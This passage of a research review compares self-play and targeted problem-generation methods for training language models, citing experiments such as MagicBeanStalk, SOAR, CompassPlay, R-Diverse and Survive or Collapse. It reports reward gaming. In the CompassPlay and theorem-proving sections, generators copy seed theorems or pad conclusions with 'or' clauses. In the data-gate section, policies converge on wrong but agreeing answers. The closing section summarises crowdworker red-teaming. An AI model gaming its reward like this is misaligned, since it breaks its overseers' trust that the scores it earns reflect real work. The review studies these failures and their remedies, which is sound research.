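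Training the generator to write difficult problems gave a small gain in programming. *QueST* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 20,000 of its problems. The policy scored 37.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 36.1 when the 20,000 problems came from the same generator without the training on difficulty.

Other studies freeze the generator while the policy keeps training. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, this lowered the overall score by 2.1 points. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports lower scores across models and benchmarks. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) found that a frozen generator gave limited gains and worsened some results on questions that require several searches.

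However, freezing the generator removes more than targeting, because training also gives it practice at writing clear, solvable problems, which would help any policy. A study could isolate the effect of targeting by training the generator against one policy and testing its problems on another, but none of these three papers reports doing so.

### Selecting problems or writing new ones

*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting problems with generating them, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and about 78,000 existing mathematics problems. For roughly 88% of the problems, the model's eight attempts were all right or all wrong. Training on the whole collection raised its average score on eight benchmarks by only 1.1 points.

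They also trained it on three smaller sets, all limited to problems it solved between one and seven times out of eight. One contained existing problems. For another, frontier models wrote variations on problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed.

The third set came from their own method, MagicBeanStalk, which breaks a failed problem into easier parts and checks that seeing those parts helps a model solve the original. It then writes harder versions of the smallest parts and combines them into a new problem. The table gives the models' average scores with output limits of 16,000 tokens, the limit used in training, and 32,000 tokens.

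| Training problems | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Selected existing problems | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Simple variations on failed problems | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 |

At the shorter limit, selection alone produced 5.8 of MagicBeanStalk's 8.3 points, and simple variations did no better than selection. At the longer limit, MagicBeanStalk's gain shrank to 1.5 points. Much of the original gain probably came from learning to finish within 16,000 tokens, which ordinary training under the same limit might also teach. On a harder set of 47 competition problems, though, MagicBeanStalk still scored 27.1% at 32,000 tokens, compared with 16.2% for the untrained model.

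In a separate test with equal numbers of problems, training on the original seed problems gave an average score of 65.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 63.9 for simple variations and 69.2 for MagicBeanStalk. Simple variations and MagicBeanStalk both started from the same seeds, so the gap between them came from how the new problems were written. Lu and colleagues didn't apply MagicBeanStalk to randomly chosen problems, so we can't tell from this study how much the choice of seeds contributed.

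Problems written for one policy can also help another. The same MagicBeanStalk problems raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's average from 72.4 to 77.9 without new filtering. Similarly, in *Beat the AI*, questions that had fooled a much weaker model gave RoBERTa most of the benefit.

### Question Begets Question

In *Question Begets Question*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems in the style of the AIME competition. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini wrote variants of problems that Qwen solved between 8 and 15 times in 16 attempts, following one of five instructions for changing a problem's structure. For example, a question about the number of zeros at the end of 100! might become one about the number of zeros at the end when it is written in base 12. The researchers then trained Qwen on 300 of the new problems, favouring those it solved about half the time.

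In the static baseline, the same writer produced five new problems for each original without measuring the policy. The table shows accuracy on 60 recent AIME problems.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 0 | 9.48% |
| Original problems | 500 | 11.53% |
| Static augmentation | 2,943 | 12.05% |
| The method's own problems, shuffled | 3,000 | 14.44% |
| The method's own problems, in order | 3,000 | 16.46% |

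Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the run on original problems isn't matched for compute, because it had only 500 updates. They checked one version of this run during training, and its accuracy peaked at 13.65% after 200 updates, then fell to 12.08%. Longer training on the original problems might not have helped, but the run's peak accuracy was well above the static baseline's final score.

The 2.02-point difference between the last two rows measures only the effect of the order of the problems. Both runs used the same 6,000 problems, which GPT-5-mini had written for successive versions of the policy, so the shuffled run can't serve as an untargeted control. The shuffled run beat static augmentation by 2.39 points. That comparison is closer to a test of generation, but the two problem sets also differed in writing instructions and filtering.

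Bao and colleagues report a better test of targeting in an appendix. They kept the writer and instructions the same but changed the seed problems. Final accuracy was 11.35% with problems that the policy solved 1 to 7 times in 16 attempts, and 11.91% with a mixture of problems solved 1 to 15 times. Neither beat static augmentation, so the method worked only with seeds that the policy could already solve most of the time. They conclude that near-successes make better seeds than hard failures, contrary to the approach of methods such as SwS.

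That conclusion needs more training runs to support it, because the reported errors of 0.2 to 0.6 points come from evaluating each trained model three times and don't include variation between training runs. The run with harder seeds reached 14.17% halfway through training, then lost that gain. With swings this large, the differences of about 2 points between the main runs could be due to chance.

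Bao and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 0% to 5.3% on 499 problems that the initial model had failed in all 16 attempts. Some of this rise would happen without training, because the model could still succeed on a later attempt. Lu and colleagues measured this effect by giving their untrained model another eight attempts at problems it had failed eight times. It answered correctly 1.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% after training on simple variations and 8.5% after MagicBeanStalk.

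### Changing Absolute Zero's reward

Absolute Zero gives its generator the highest reward for problems that the policy rarely solves. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, changed that reward to favour problems with a pass rate of 50%, as R-Zero does. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. Chae and colleagues infer that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of its system.

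The result is a good reason not to assume that 50% is the best target everywhere. But it compares two ways of targeting, so it doesn't show whether either one beats untargeted generation. The two systems also get their answer keys in different ways, which may affect which difficulty works best.

Chae and colleagues also compared the trained models with their base models, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and then moved slightly ahead with many, though that lead wasn't statistically significant.

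For example, a hypothetical policy solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second.

| | One attempt, average | At least one success in 64, average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 86% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the policy much more reliable on one problem, but the policy no longer solves the other, which it used to solve occasionally. A benchmark that allows one attempt would show only the improvement. Chae and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that self-play mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They tested only one framework, Absolute Zero, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and acknowledge that other frameworks or larger models may behave differently.

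### Rewarding the student's progress

A difficulty reward assumes that problems of moderate difficulty will help the policy learn. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measured the learning directly. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as teacher and student, and a set of problems that the model failed 128 times out of 128. Each step works as follows:

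1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 problems with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. A copy of the student trains on each set for 10 updates. SOAR repeats this four times per set to reduce noise.
3. SOAR tests the trained copies on a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for a set is the average improvement in accuracy over the untrained student.
4. The student normally returns to its earlier state. If recent rewards have been high enough, SOAR keeps a trained copy as the new student.

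Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on the hard problems together with 128 problems from the finished teacher. For comparison, they trained another teacher with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The table shows the share of held-out hard problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts, with standard deviations across runs. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

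| Training problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6% | 8.2 ± 1.0% |
| Hard problems only, four times the samples | 12.4 ± 7.4% | not given |
| With problems from the difficulty-rewarded teacher | 14.1 ± 7.5% | 9.6 ± 2.1% |
| With problems from the progress-rewarded teacher | 19.1 ± 3.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |
| With 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9% | 11.9 ± 0.9% |

Rewarding progress worked better than rewarding difficulty in a comparison that used equal numbers of problems and several independently trained teachers. But ordinary human-written problems did slightly better still on both tests. SOAR is therefore most clearly useful in subjects where a developer has no suitable easier problems.

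One of the three difficulty-rewarded teachers produced problems that hardly helped, which accounts for part of the gap. The difficulty reward also made the problems much less varied. Yet 55.5% of the difficulty-rewarded teacher's answers were correct when graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 36.5% of the progress-rewarded teacher's. Variety apparently mattered more than correct answers here, perhaps because the students also trained on real problems with correct answers.

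An untrained teacher also helped students. On MATH and HARP, its best students did about as well as the progress-rewarded teacher's, but its results were less reliable. On OlympiadBench, the two teachers' results largely overlapped. Training also made the questions clearer. Claude classified 42.4% of the untrained teacher's questions as ambiguous, compared with 21.3% of the progress-rewarded teacher's. So some of the benefit of training the teacher may have come from clearer questions, which would help any student.

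The baseline with four times the samples doesn't match SOAR's total compute. According to the paper, training a teacher took between 1,536 and 1,920 GPU-hours, and training a new student took about 96. Even if the extra samples quadrupled the compute needed to train a student, that baseline would have used only about a quarter as much as training the teacher.

### CompassPlay: estimating progress from gradients

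*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates progress without training extra students. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each of a model's weights would affect its loss, or error. Let g be the gradient from a new problem with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient from a set of reference problems that represent the desired skill. A small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the loss on the reference problems by approximately

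η × (g · g_ref),

where the dot product g · g_ref is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. CompassPlay divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose g_ref is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. CompassPlay prefers the second problem because all of its effect is in the desired direction. As in Absolute Zero, only problems that the policy solves some of the time can earn this reward.

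The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on generated coding tasks, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Policy only, no reward for the generator | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The run without a generator reward produced 82% of Absolute Zero's gain in coding and slightly more than all of it in mathematics. The corresponding shares of CompassPlay's gains were 71% and 76%. These shares are approximate because that baseline had only one run. Its generator still changed during training because it shared weights with the policy. The 82% figure for coding is close to the 80% that Zhao and colleagues' original ablation implies for the overall score.

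CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, averaged over three runs. The mathematics result is less certain, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The topic mix might also explain the mathematics gain, because CompassPlay's reference problems came from the MATH training set and one of the five mathematics tests uses MATH problems. Absolute Zero's generator was not guided by reference problems.

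Computing the gradients makes each training step about 37% longer, and most of CompassPlay's lead over the difficulty reward disappears when both get the same GPU time. After 60 GPU-hours, CompassPlay scored 57.2 in coding and 47.1 in mathematics, while the difficulty reward scored 57.4 and 46.9. After 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

CompassPlay's reported 40% saving in GPU-hours comes from a different experiment, on theorems with computer-checked proofs. CompassPlay needed 2,787 GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as the difficulty reward did in 4,652. But progress had slowed so much by then that a small lead in theorems produced a large saving in GPU-hours. After 150 rounds, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems and the difficulty reward had proved 2,010. With only one run per method, a lead of 21 theorems is weak evidence for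 such a large saving.

The theorem experiment also exposed a flaw in the reward. The generator wrote each new theorem from a seed theorem, and the seed's proof supplied the reference gradient, so the generator could easily score highly by copying the seed. At one point, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. In a later check, 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from the names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the seed kept near-copies below 0.5% in later rounds. The 40% saving comes from this corrected version.

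*CompassPlay* also includes the closest thing to a failed replication of SOAR. Its version of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours and scored below the untrained model, with 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in mathematics. This is only weak evidence against the original result, because it comes from a single run of 20 steps, whereas Sundaram and colleagues used up to 200. The run also used a different model and departed from the original procedure in five ways.

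### Preference training

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at a fixed annotation budget, using three families of models and two tasks. Synthetic data achieved high win rates at a small fraction of the cost, but adding more of it stopped helping early. Splitting the budget between the two kinds of data didn't combine their strengths, and the quality of human data varied widely by source. An 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic data, so data from a stronger model might keep helping for longer.

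The study does not settle whether a small amount of targeted human data could extend those gains at lower cost. It does show that the choice of budget can change which method looks better. For example, one round of eva roughly matched 10,000 new human prompts, but eva would probably do better at equal cost because people have to write the human prompts. An equal-cost comparison would also help untargeted generation, which doesn't require measuring the policy before writing prompts.

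Among the preference experiments in the table below, eva has the most complete set of baselines. Untargeted rewriting produced about 70% of eva's gain on difficult prompts, though with only one training seed. A dash in the table means the study has no clear test of that kind.

| Study | Old prompts, more training | Selection alone | Untargeted generation | Human or curated prompts | Equal total compute |
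|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eva (preferences) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| ReverseGen (safety, honesty, mathematics) | – | – | Yes | Honesty only | – |
| AdvGame (safety preferences) | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| SCOPE (open-ended tasks) | – | – | Generator frozen | Yes | – |
| Kaushik and colleagues (question answering) | – | – | Yes, by people | Same questions | – |
| Liang and colleagues (mathematics) | Yes | Existing problems only | – | – | – |
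| *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* | Equal number of examples | – | Yes | – | Stronger model's tokens, one dataset |
| Lu and colleagues (mathematics) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Bao and colleagues (mathematics) | 500 updates against 3,000 | – | Different instructions | – | – |
| Sundaram and colleagues (mathematics) | Four times the samples | – | Yes | Yes | – |
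| *CompassPlay* (code and proofs) | – | – | Yes | – | Against a difficulty reward |

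## Long-run studies: invalid tasks, repetition and collapse

Most of the experiments described above ran for only a few rounds, and R-Zero's smaller model was already getting worse by the fourth. In longer runs, the generator and the policy can go wrong together. The generator may write tasks with no right answer, reword old tasks, or write valid tasks that teach the policy nothing.

### Training with and without a data gate

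Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied two decisions separately: which generated tasks enter the training pool, and how to reward the policy for its answers. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both generator and policy for up to 700 steps. As in Absolute Zero, the generator writes a short Python program with an input, and the policy predicts the output. The experiments varied three things:

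- Data gate: when it is on, a task enters the pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any task in a readable format enters.
- Policy's reward: an answer earns either 1 for matching the program's real output, or the share of the 16 sampled answers that agree with it.
- Generator's reward: this is 1 minus the policy's pass rate, measured against either the real output or the output that the generator claimed when it wrote the task.

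Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations, on Python and on a small artificial language. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

| Generator's reward uses | Policy's reward uses | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
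| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, a policy rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well on Python as one rewarded for correct answers. With the gate off, every policy ended up scoring far below the untrained model, including the one whose two rewards were both based on real outputs. These policies also collapsed on two related tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

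### Why wrong answers earn rewards

Suppose a program prints a set of words, which Python may print in a different order each time. The policy gives 16 answers, of which twelve are "None" and four list the words in a plausible order. Each "None" earns 12/16, or 0.75, and each of the other four earns 0.25, so training makes "None" more common. Once all 16 answers are "None", each earns the full reward of 1. Because the rewards within the group no longer differ, nothing pushes the policy back towards better answers.

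Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks can earn high reward and do harm, because a policy's answers agree most easily when a task is ambiguous. They measured the gap between the policy's agreement reward and its real accuracy. Without the gate, the gap rose to almost 1 within about 200 steps, so the policy was earning nearly full reward for answers that were nearly all wrong. With the gate on and both rewards based on the model's own outputs, the gap stayed near zero, probably because a program with a fixed output gives independent attempts a correct answer to agree on.

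The policies rewarded for matching real outputs also failed, but because their generators filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Matching the recorded output of these programs taught the policies very little.

### Why a better-informed generator sped up the collapse

Without the gate, a policy rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when its generator was rewarded using real outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the better-informed generator's clean, well-structured programs, which let the policy quickly settle on a shared answer. The policy's reward doesn't require that answer to be right. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67, so a well-informed generator isn't harmful in itself.

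This result is less secure than the main one. The explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The final scores on the artificial language also show the opposite pattern, at 0.38 with the better-informed generator and 0.18 without it. The table has only one figure for each combination and no error bars.

### What the artificial language rules out

The collapses in Python could have had causes specific to Python. The model had seen a lot of Python code in pretraining, Python outputs can be ambiguous, and running programs can introduce errors. The model had never seen the artificial language. It has 15 operators, such as addition and "greater than," and every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

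Without the gate, policies rewarded for agreement still fell well below their starting accuracy, so Python's peculiarities can't fully explain the decline. Policies rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. They didn't need the gate because the language can't produce an ambiguous output. So the claim that no reward is enough without a gate holds only where tasks can be ambiguous, as requests to a chatbot nearly always can be.

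The artificial-language experiment provides less evidence about how much the gate helps learning. Each score comes from 150 test problems, so its standard error is about 0.04. The two large drops are clear, but the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it could easily be due to chance.

### A leaking gate

Real filters let some bad tasks through. Pu and colleagues simulated this by admitting a random share of the tasks that failed the check, using the rewards based on claimed outputs and agreement. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between reward and real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

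A developer who watched only the average over several kinds of test would have noticed the problem even later. At a leak rate of 40%, the policy could no longer do the task it was training on, but the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%.

The leak rate is the share of invalid tasks that the filter admits, which can differ greatly from the share of admitted tasks that are invalid. If half the generator's tasks are invalid, a 5% leak rate makes about 5% of the admitted tasks invalid. If 90% are invalid, the same leak rate makes 31% of the admitted tasks invalid. So if the generator drifts towards invalid tasks, the admitted set gets worse even though the filter hasn't changed. This may be why errors do so much damage in self-play. Pu and colleagues contrast their results with a study of fixed tasks,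 in which a checker that was wrong up to 15% of the time did little damage.

Even with the strict gate, the policy learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks, and levelled off after about 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's tasks entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the generator's limited ability to write new tasks of suitable difficulty, not to the gate. The share of its tasks that entered the pool was about the same at every leak rate up to 20%, and rose only where training had already collapsed. Introducing a 5% leak after 150 clean steps didn't help either. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. The same leak from the start had done almost no harm, so either late leaks do more harm or single runs vary a lot. Pu and colleagues suggest keeping the gate strict and adding outside tasks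 from time to time.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. It attributes stagnation to a lack of new information that the model can learn, and argues that systems should seek it out.

### Human examples as an anchor

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, blamed R-Zero's early plateau on drift, in which a model keeps reinforcing its own mistakes and biases, and on a loss of diversity, as its questions converge on familiar patterns.

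Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of R-Zero's questions with a score based on pairs of neighbouring words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It rose again only as the questions became extremely long, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs regardless of what they ask. The questions also got harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length. A developer tracking only diversity and difficulty would have seen both improving after the initial drop.

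Their method, R-Few, starts from R-Zero and adds a small set of human examples, either 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions (about 2,300 or 11,600). The generator receives between zero and five of them each time it writes a question. The policy trains on human and generated questions of medium difficulty, and the human ones count double. With the human examples added, question diversity and length stayed stable.

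The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. The last row is a model trained on the full collection.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, documents only | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

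A few thousand human examples helped both models, but it isn't clear how. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on those examples, so some of the gain may come from training on good questions with reliable answers. Training the generator also mattered, since without it the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to R-Zero's 67.6.

The choice of examples also affects what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues drew the human examples from a single subject, test scores generally rose most in that subject. A developer could therefore choose examples to correct a wrong mix of topics, but an unrepresentative set would presumably create one.

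### Different wording, same skill

Two questions can share few words and still require the same calculation. A farmyard has 35 heads and 94 legs. If all the animals are rabbits or chickens, how many are rabbits? A car park has 35 vehicles and 94 wheels. If all the vehicles are cars or motorcycles, how many are cars? The answer to both questions is 12.

R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch, so it would miss this repetition, as well as any question reused from an earlier round. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's repetition penalty kept falling while its questions became more repetitive. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. It was told to count any shared method as duplication and to lean towards "duplicate" when unsure, so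 the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

R-Diverse measures similarity by method instead of wording. A coding model turns each question into a short program with the story removed, and another model converts the program into a vector, a list of numbers. Questions solved in the same way should have similar vectors. The generator then pays a penalty based on its new question's similarity to the stored questions from earlier rounds:

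penalty = 0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25).

If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest earlier question and 0.35 to earlier questions on average, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The difficulty reward can't exceed 0.5, so this cancels at least half of it. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages questions that resemble many earlier ones. Old questions also make up 30% of the policy's training set, to limit forgetting.

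Over five rounds, R-Diverse steadily raised the 4B model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, close to its starting score. R-Diverse's final score dropped to 49.6 without the penalty for resembling earlier questions, and to 50.5 when the method went back to comparing questions by their wording.

Both methods set answer keys by majority vote, so R-Diverse's longer improvement suggests that repetition caused some of R-Zero's decline. How much is unclear, because Li, He and colleagues don't report how often R-Diverse's keys were right. Scores on individual tests were also noisier than the steady average. The AIME 2025 score, for example, went from 2.2 to 16.0 between the second and fourth rounds. More than half of R-Diverse's questions still counted as duplicates, though the share fell from 59% to 53%.

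### Valid problems that teach nothing

A perfect checker doesn't prevent every kind of collapse. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the policy could never earn reward for a false proof. The goal was to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, which were later used to test CompassPlay. For each unproved theorem, the generator wrote a related, easier one for the policy to practice on.

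When rewarded only for difficulty, the generator eventually produced long, convoluted statements. More than 80% had conclusions containing "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This probably happened because adding alternatives to a conclusion makes it clumsier without making it false. If "x = 2" follows from the premises, so does "x = 2 or y > 7 or z is prime". The generator can therefore lower the pass rate with little risk of making statements impossible to prove. These statements gave the policy more solvable practice problems, but it proved fewer of the target theorems.

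The remedy is a Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each practice problem:

score = relevance (0 to 5) + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Complexity runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary premises. The score can't go below zero, and it is zero when complexity is 3 or 4, regardless of relevance. The generator's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. With the Guide, problems stayed roughly similar to the targets in length and structure for 200 rounds.

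The scoring rules nearly guarantee that part of the result, because they penalize unrelated "or" clauses. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rules after reading the problems generated in a long trial run and noting their flaws. The number of theorems proved is better evidence, and it was higher with the Guide throughout training. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the policy would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved such predictions by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is small.

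Two other changes to the generator hurt results more than removing the Guide did. A generator that was given neither the target theorems nor a Guide produced no improvement over training on the targets alone. A generator that was never trained helped at first, but the policy soon mastered the kinds of problem that generator wrote.

The policy can also lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its attempts at each problem became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, which left the generator with almost no reward to learn from. They avoided this by training the policy only on its correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

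### Comparing the remedies

The measured effects below come from different tasks and tests, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What can still go wrong | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity filter | Tasks with no fixed answer | Repetition; valid but useless tasks | Python accuracy 0.67 instead of 0.007 (Pu and colleagues) |
| Human examples | Loss of diversity; inflated length | Wrong answer keys on generated questions | 8B average 56.7 instead of 53.7 (R-Few) |
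| Documents | Invented facts; a shortage of new subjects | Tasks that ignore the document | 4B average 43.9 instead of 40.7 (SPICE) |
| Penalty for resembling earlier tasks | Repetition across rounds | Novelty for its own sake | 4B mathematics 52.6 instead of 49.6 (R-Diverse) |
| Score for relevance and clarity | Convoluted or irrelevant tasks | Flaws that the scoring rules don't mention | Predicted ceiling 67.1% instead of 65.5% (Bailey and colleagues) |

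A validity filter should come first, because without one the other remedies may only vary or refine bad tasks. But a filter isn't enough on its own. Bailey and colleagues' practice problems were theorems with perfectly reliable checks, and they still became useless.

Novelty is a poor goal by itself. In *CompassPlay*, a generator rewarded only for differing from its seed theorem stopped copying, but the policy proved an average of 7.9 fewer theorems than with a difficulty reward. Rewarding both novelty and usefulness gave 13.6 more. These differences are small for single runs on 3,323 theorems. Still, the result makes sense because a nonsensical problem is also novel.

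Human examples and documents both bring in material that the model didn't write, and they did about equally well in Yu and colleagues' table. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) supports using such material. It describes training entirely on a model's own output as unstable in theory and recommends capping the synthetic share at a level that depends on the task. The theory concerns models that learn to imitate their own outputs, so the exact limits may not apply to training with rewards. In eva, original prompts make up 20% of each offline training set, but Ye and colleagues chose that share without a theory of what would be safe.

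### A data gate for open-ended prompts

Pu and colleagues' gate relies on running a Python program twice, which can't be done with an open-ended prompt such as "Help me apologize to my sister". In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank checking signals from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work, and find that the strongest self-improvement results come with the strongest signals. A gate for open-ended prompts will have to use signals from the lower part of that ranking.

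SCOPE provides the best evidence that even a weak gate can help. Its judge rejects a task unless the task names things that the policy can look up and relates to its source document. Kwan and colleagues removed these checks in an experiment with Qwen3-8B. Scores stayed close to the full method's for two rounds, and the gate's benefit appeared only in the third. In that round, the average without the checks fell to 37.4, just below the untrained model's 37.7, while the full method reached 43.1. The generator had shifted to generic tasks, but these still earned middling scores, so its difficulty reward did not reveal the problem.

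Some checks need neither a judge nor execution. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) generates requests that a model should answer by calling a software tool. Simple code checks that the right tool is on the list provided, that the call includes every required argument, and that the argument values appear in the request. If the expected call books a table for six but the request never mentions a number, the task loses reward. A similar check for chatbot prompts could reject any request to summarize a missing attachment.

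Tool-R0 also draws each task's subject and format from proportions that the developer sets, to keep the generator from repeating a few kinds of task. For a chatbot, those proportions could come from user logs, which would help to control the mix of topics but wouldn't guarantee variety within a topic. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* warns that generators tend to produce tidy, familiar tasks and too few of the rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. R-Diverse's measure of variety wouldn't help much with this, because a task such as writing an apology has no underlying program to compare.

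The closest equivalent to running a program twice may be to judge a pair of responses more than once. A developer could ask several judges which response is better, show them the responses in both orders, and admit the prompt only if the verdicts match. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. They agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of those verdicts are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every pair and accuracy stays at 70%. Agreement is therefore useful only if the judges make different errors, and it can't replace a separate check that the prompt is answerable. If a prompt asks for next Saturday's lottery numbers, both judges might prefer the response that confidently invents them. Requiring agreement would also reject many legitimate prompts, such as requests for poems, where good judges disagree because their tastes differ.

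None of these studies tested a gate like this in preference training, so a developer would need to measure what share of the prompts it admits are bad. If 5% are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding none in a sample of 300 would put the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. People would have to repeat the check every round because the generator keeps changing. They should also label some response pairs from the latest prompts. Growing disagreement between their labels and the judge's could reveal a problem before the benchmark scores do, as the gap between reward and accuracy did in Pu and colleagues' experiment.

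## Reports from the developers of deployed models

Anthropic and Meta have described having people write prompts for successive versions of a model. Since 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described using automated attackers to write malicious text that they then train on. These accounts matter because real users used the models, whereas most of the academic experiments used small, undeployed ones. But companies change many things at once when developing a product, so their results rarely show how much the new prompts contributed.

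### People writing prompts for each new version

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early data collection in detail. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, which offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the better response. For the red-team data, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the worse one. The researchers collected comparisons in three stages.

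| Model that people talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, showing only its highest-scoring responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-team comparisons came from the initial model. The workers who collected the helpfulness data used newer versions as the model improved, but they weren't looking for its weaknesses.

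Crowdworkers preferred the models trained with the newer data. Bai and colleagues also ran a comparison with the amount of data held fixed, which supported the same conclusion. But fresh conversations contain both new prompts and new responses, so we can't tell which helped. The workforce also changed during the project and probably improved. Bai and colleagues suspect experienced workers may have drifted toward more esoteric conversations because the researchers discouraged repetition. If so, prompts can drift even when nobody pays the writers to fool a model.

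Bai and colleagues asked red-team workers to choose the worse response, and each conversation continued from that choice, so conversations tended to become more harmful. They believe this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend continuing from the better response.

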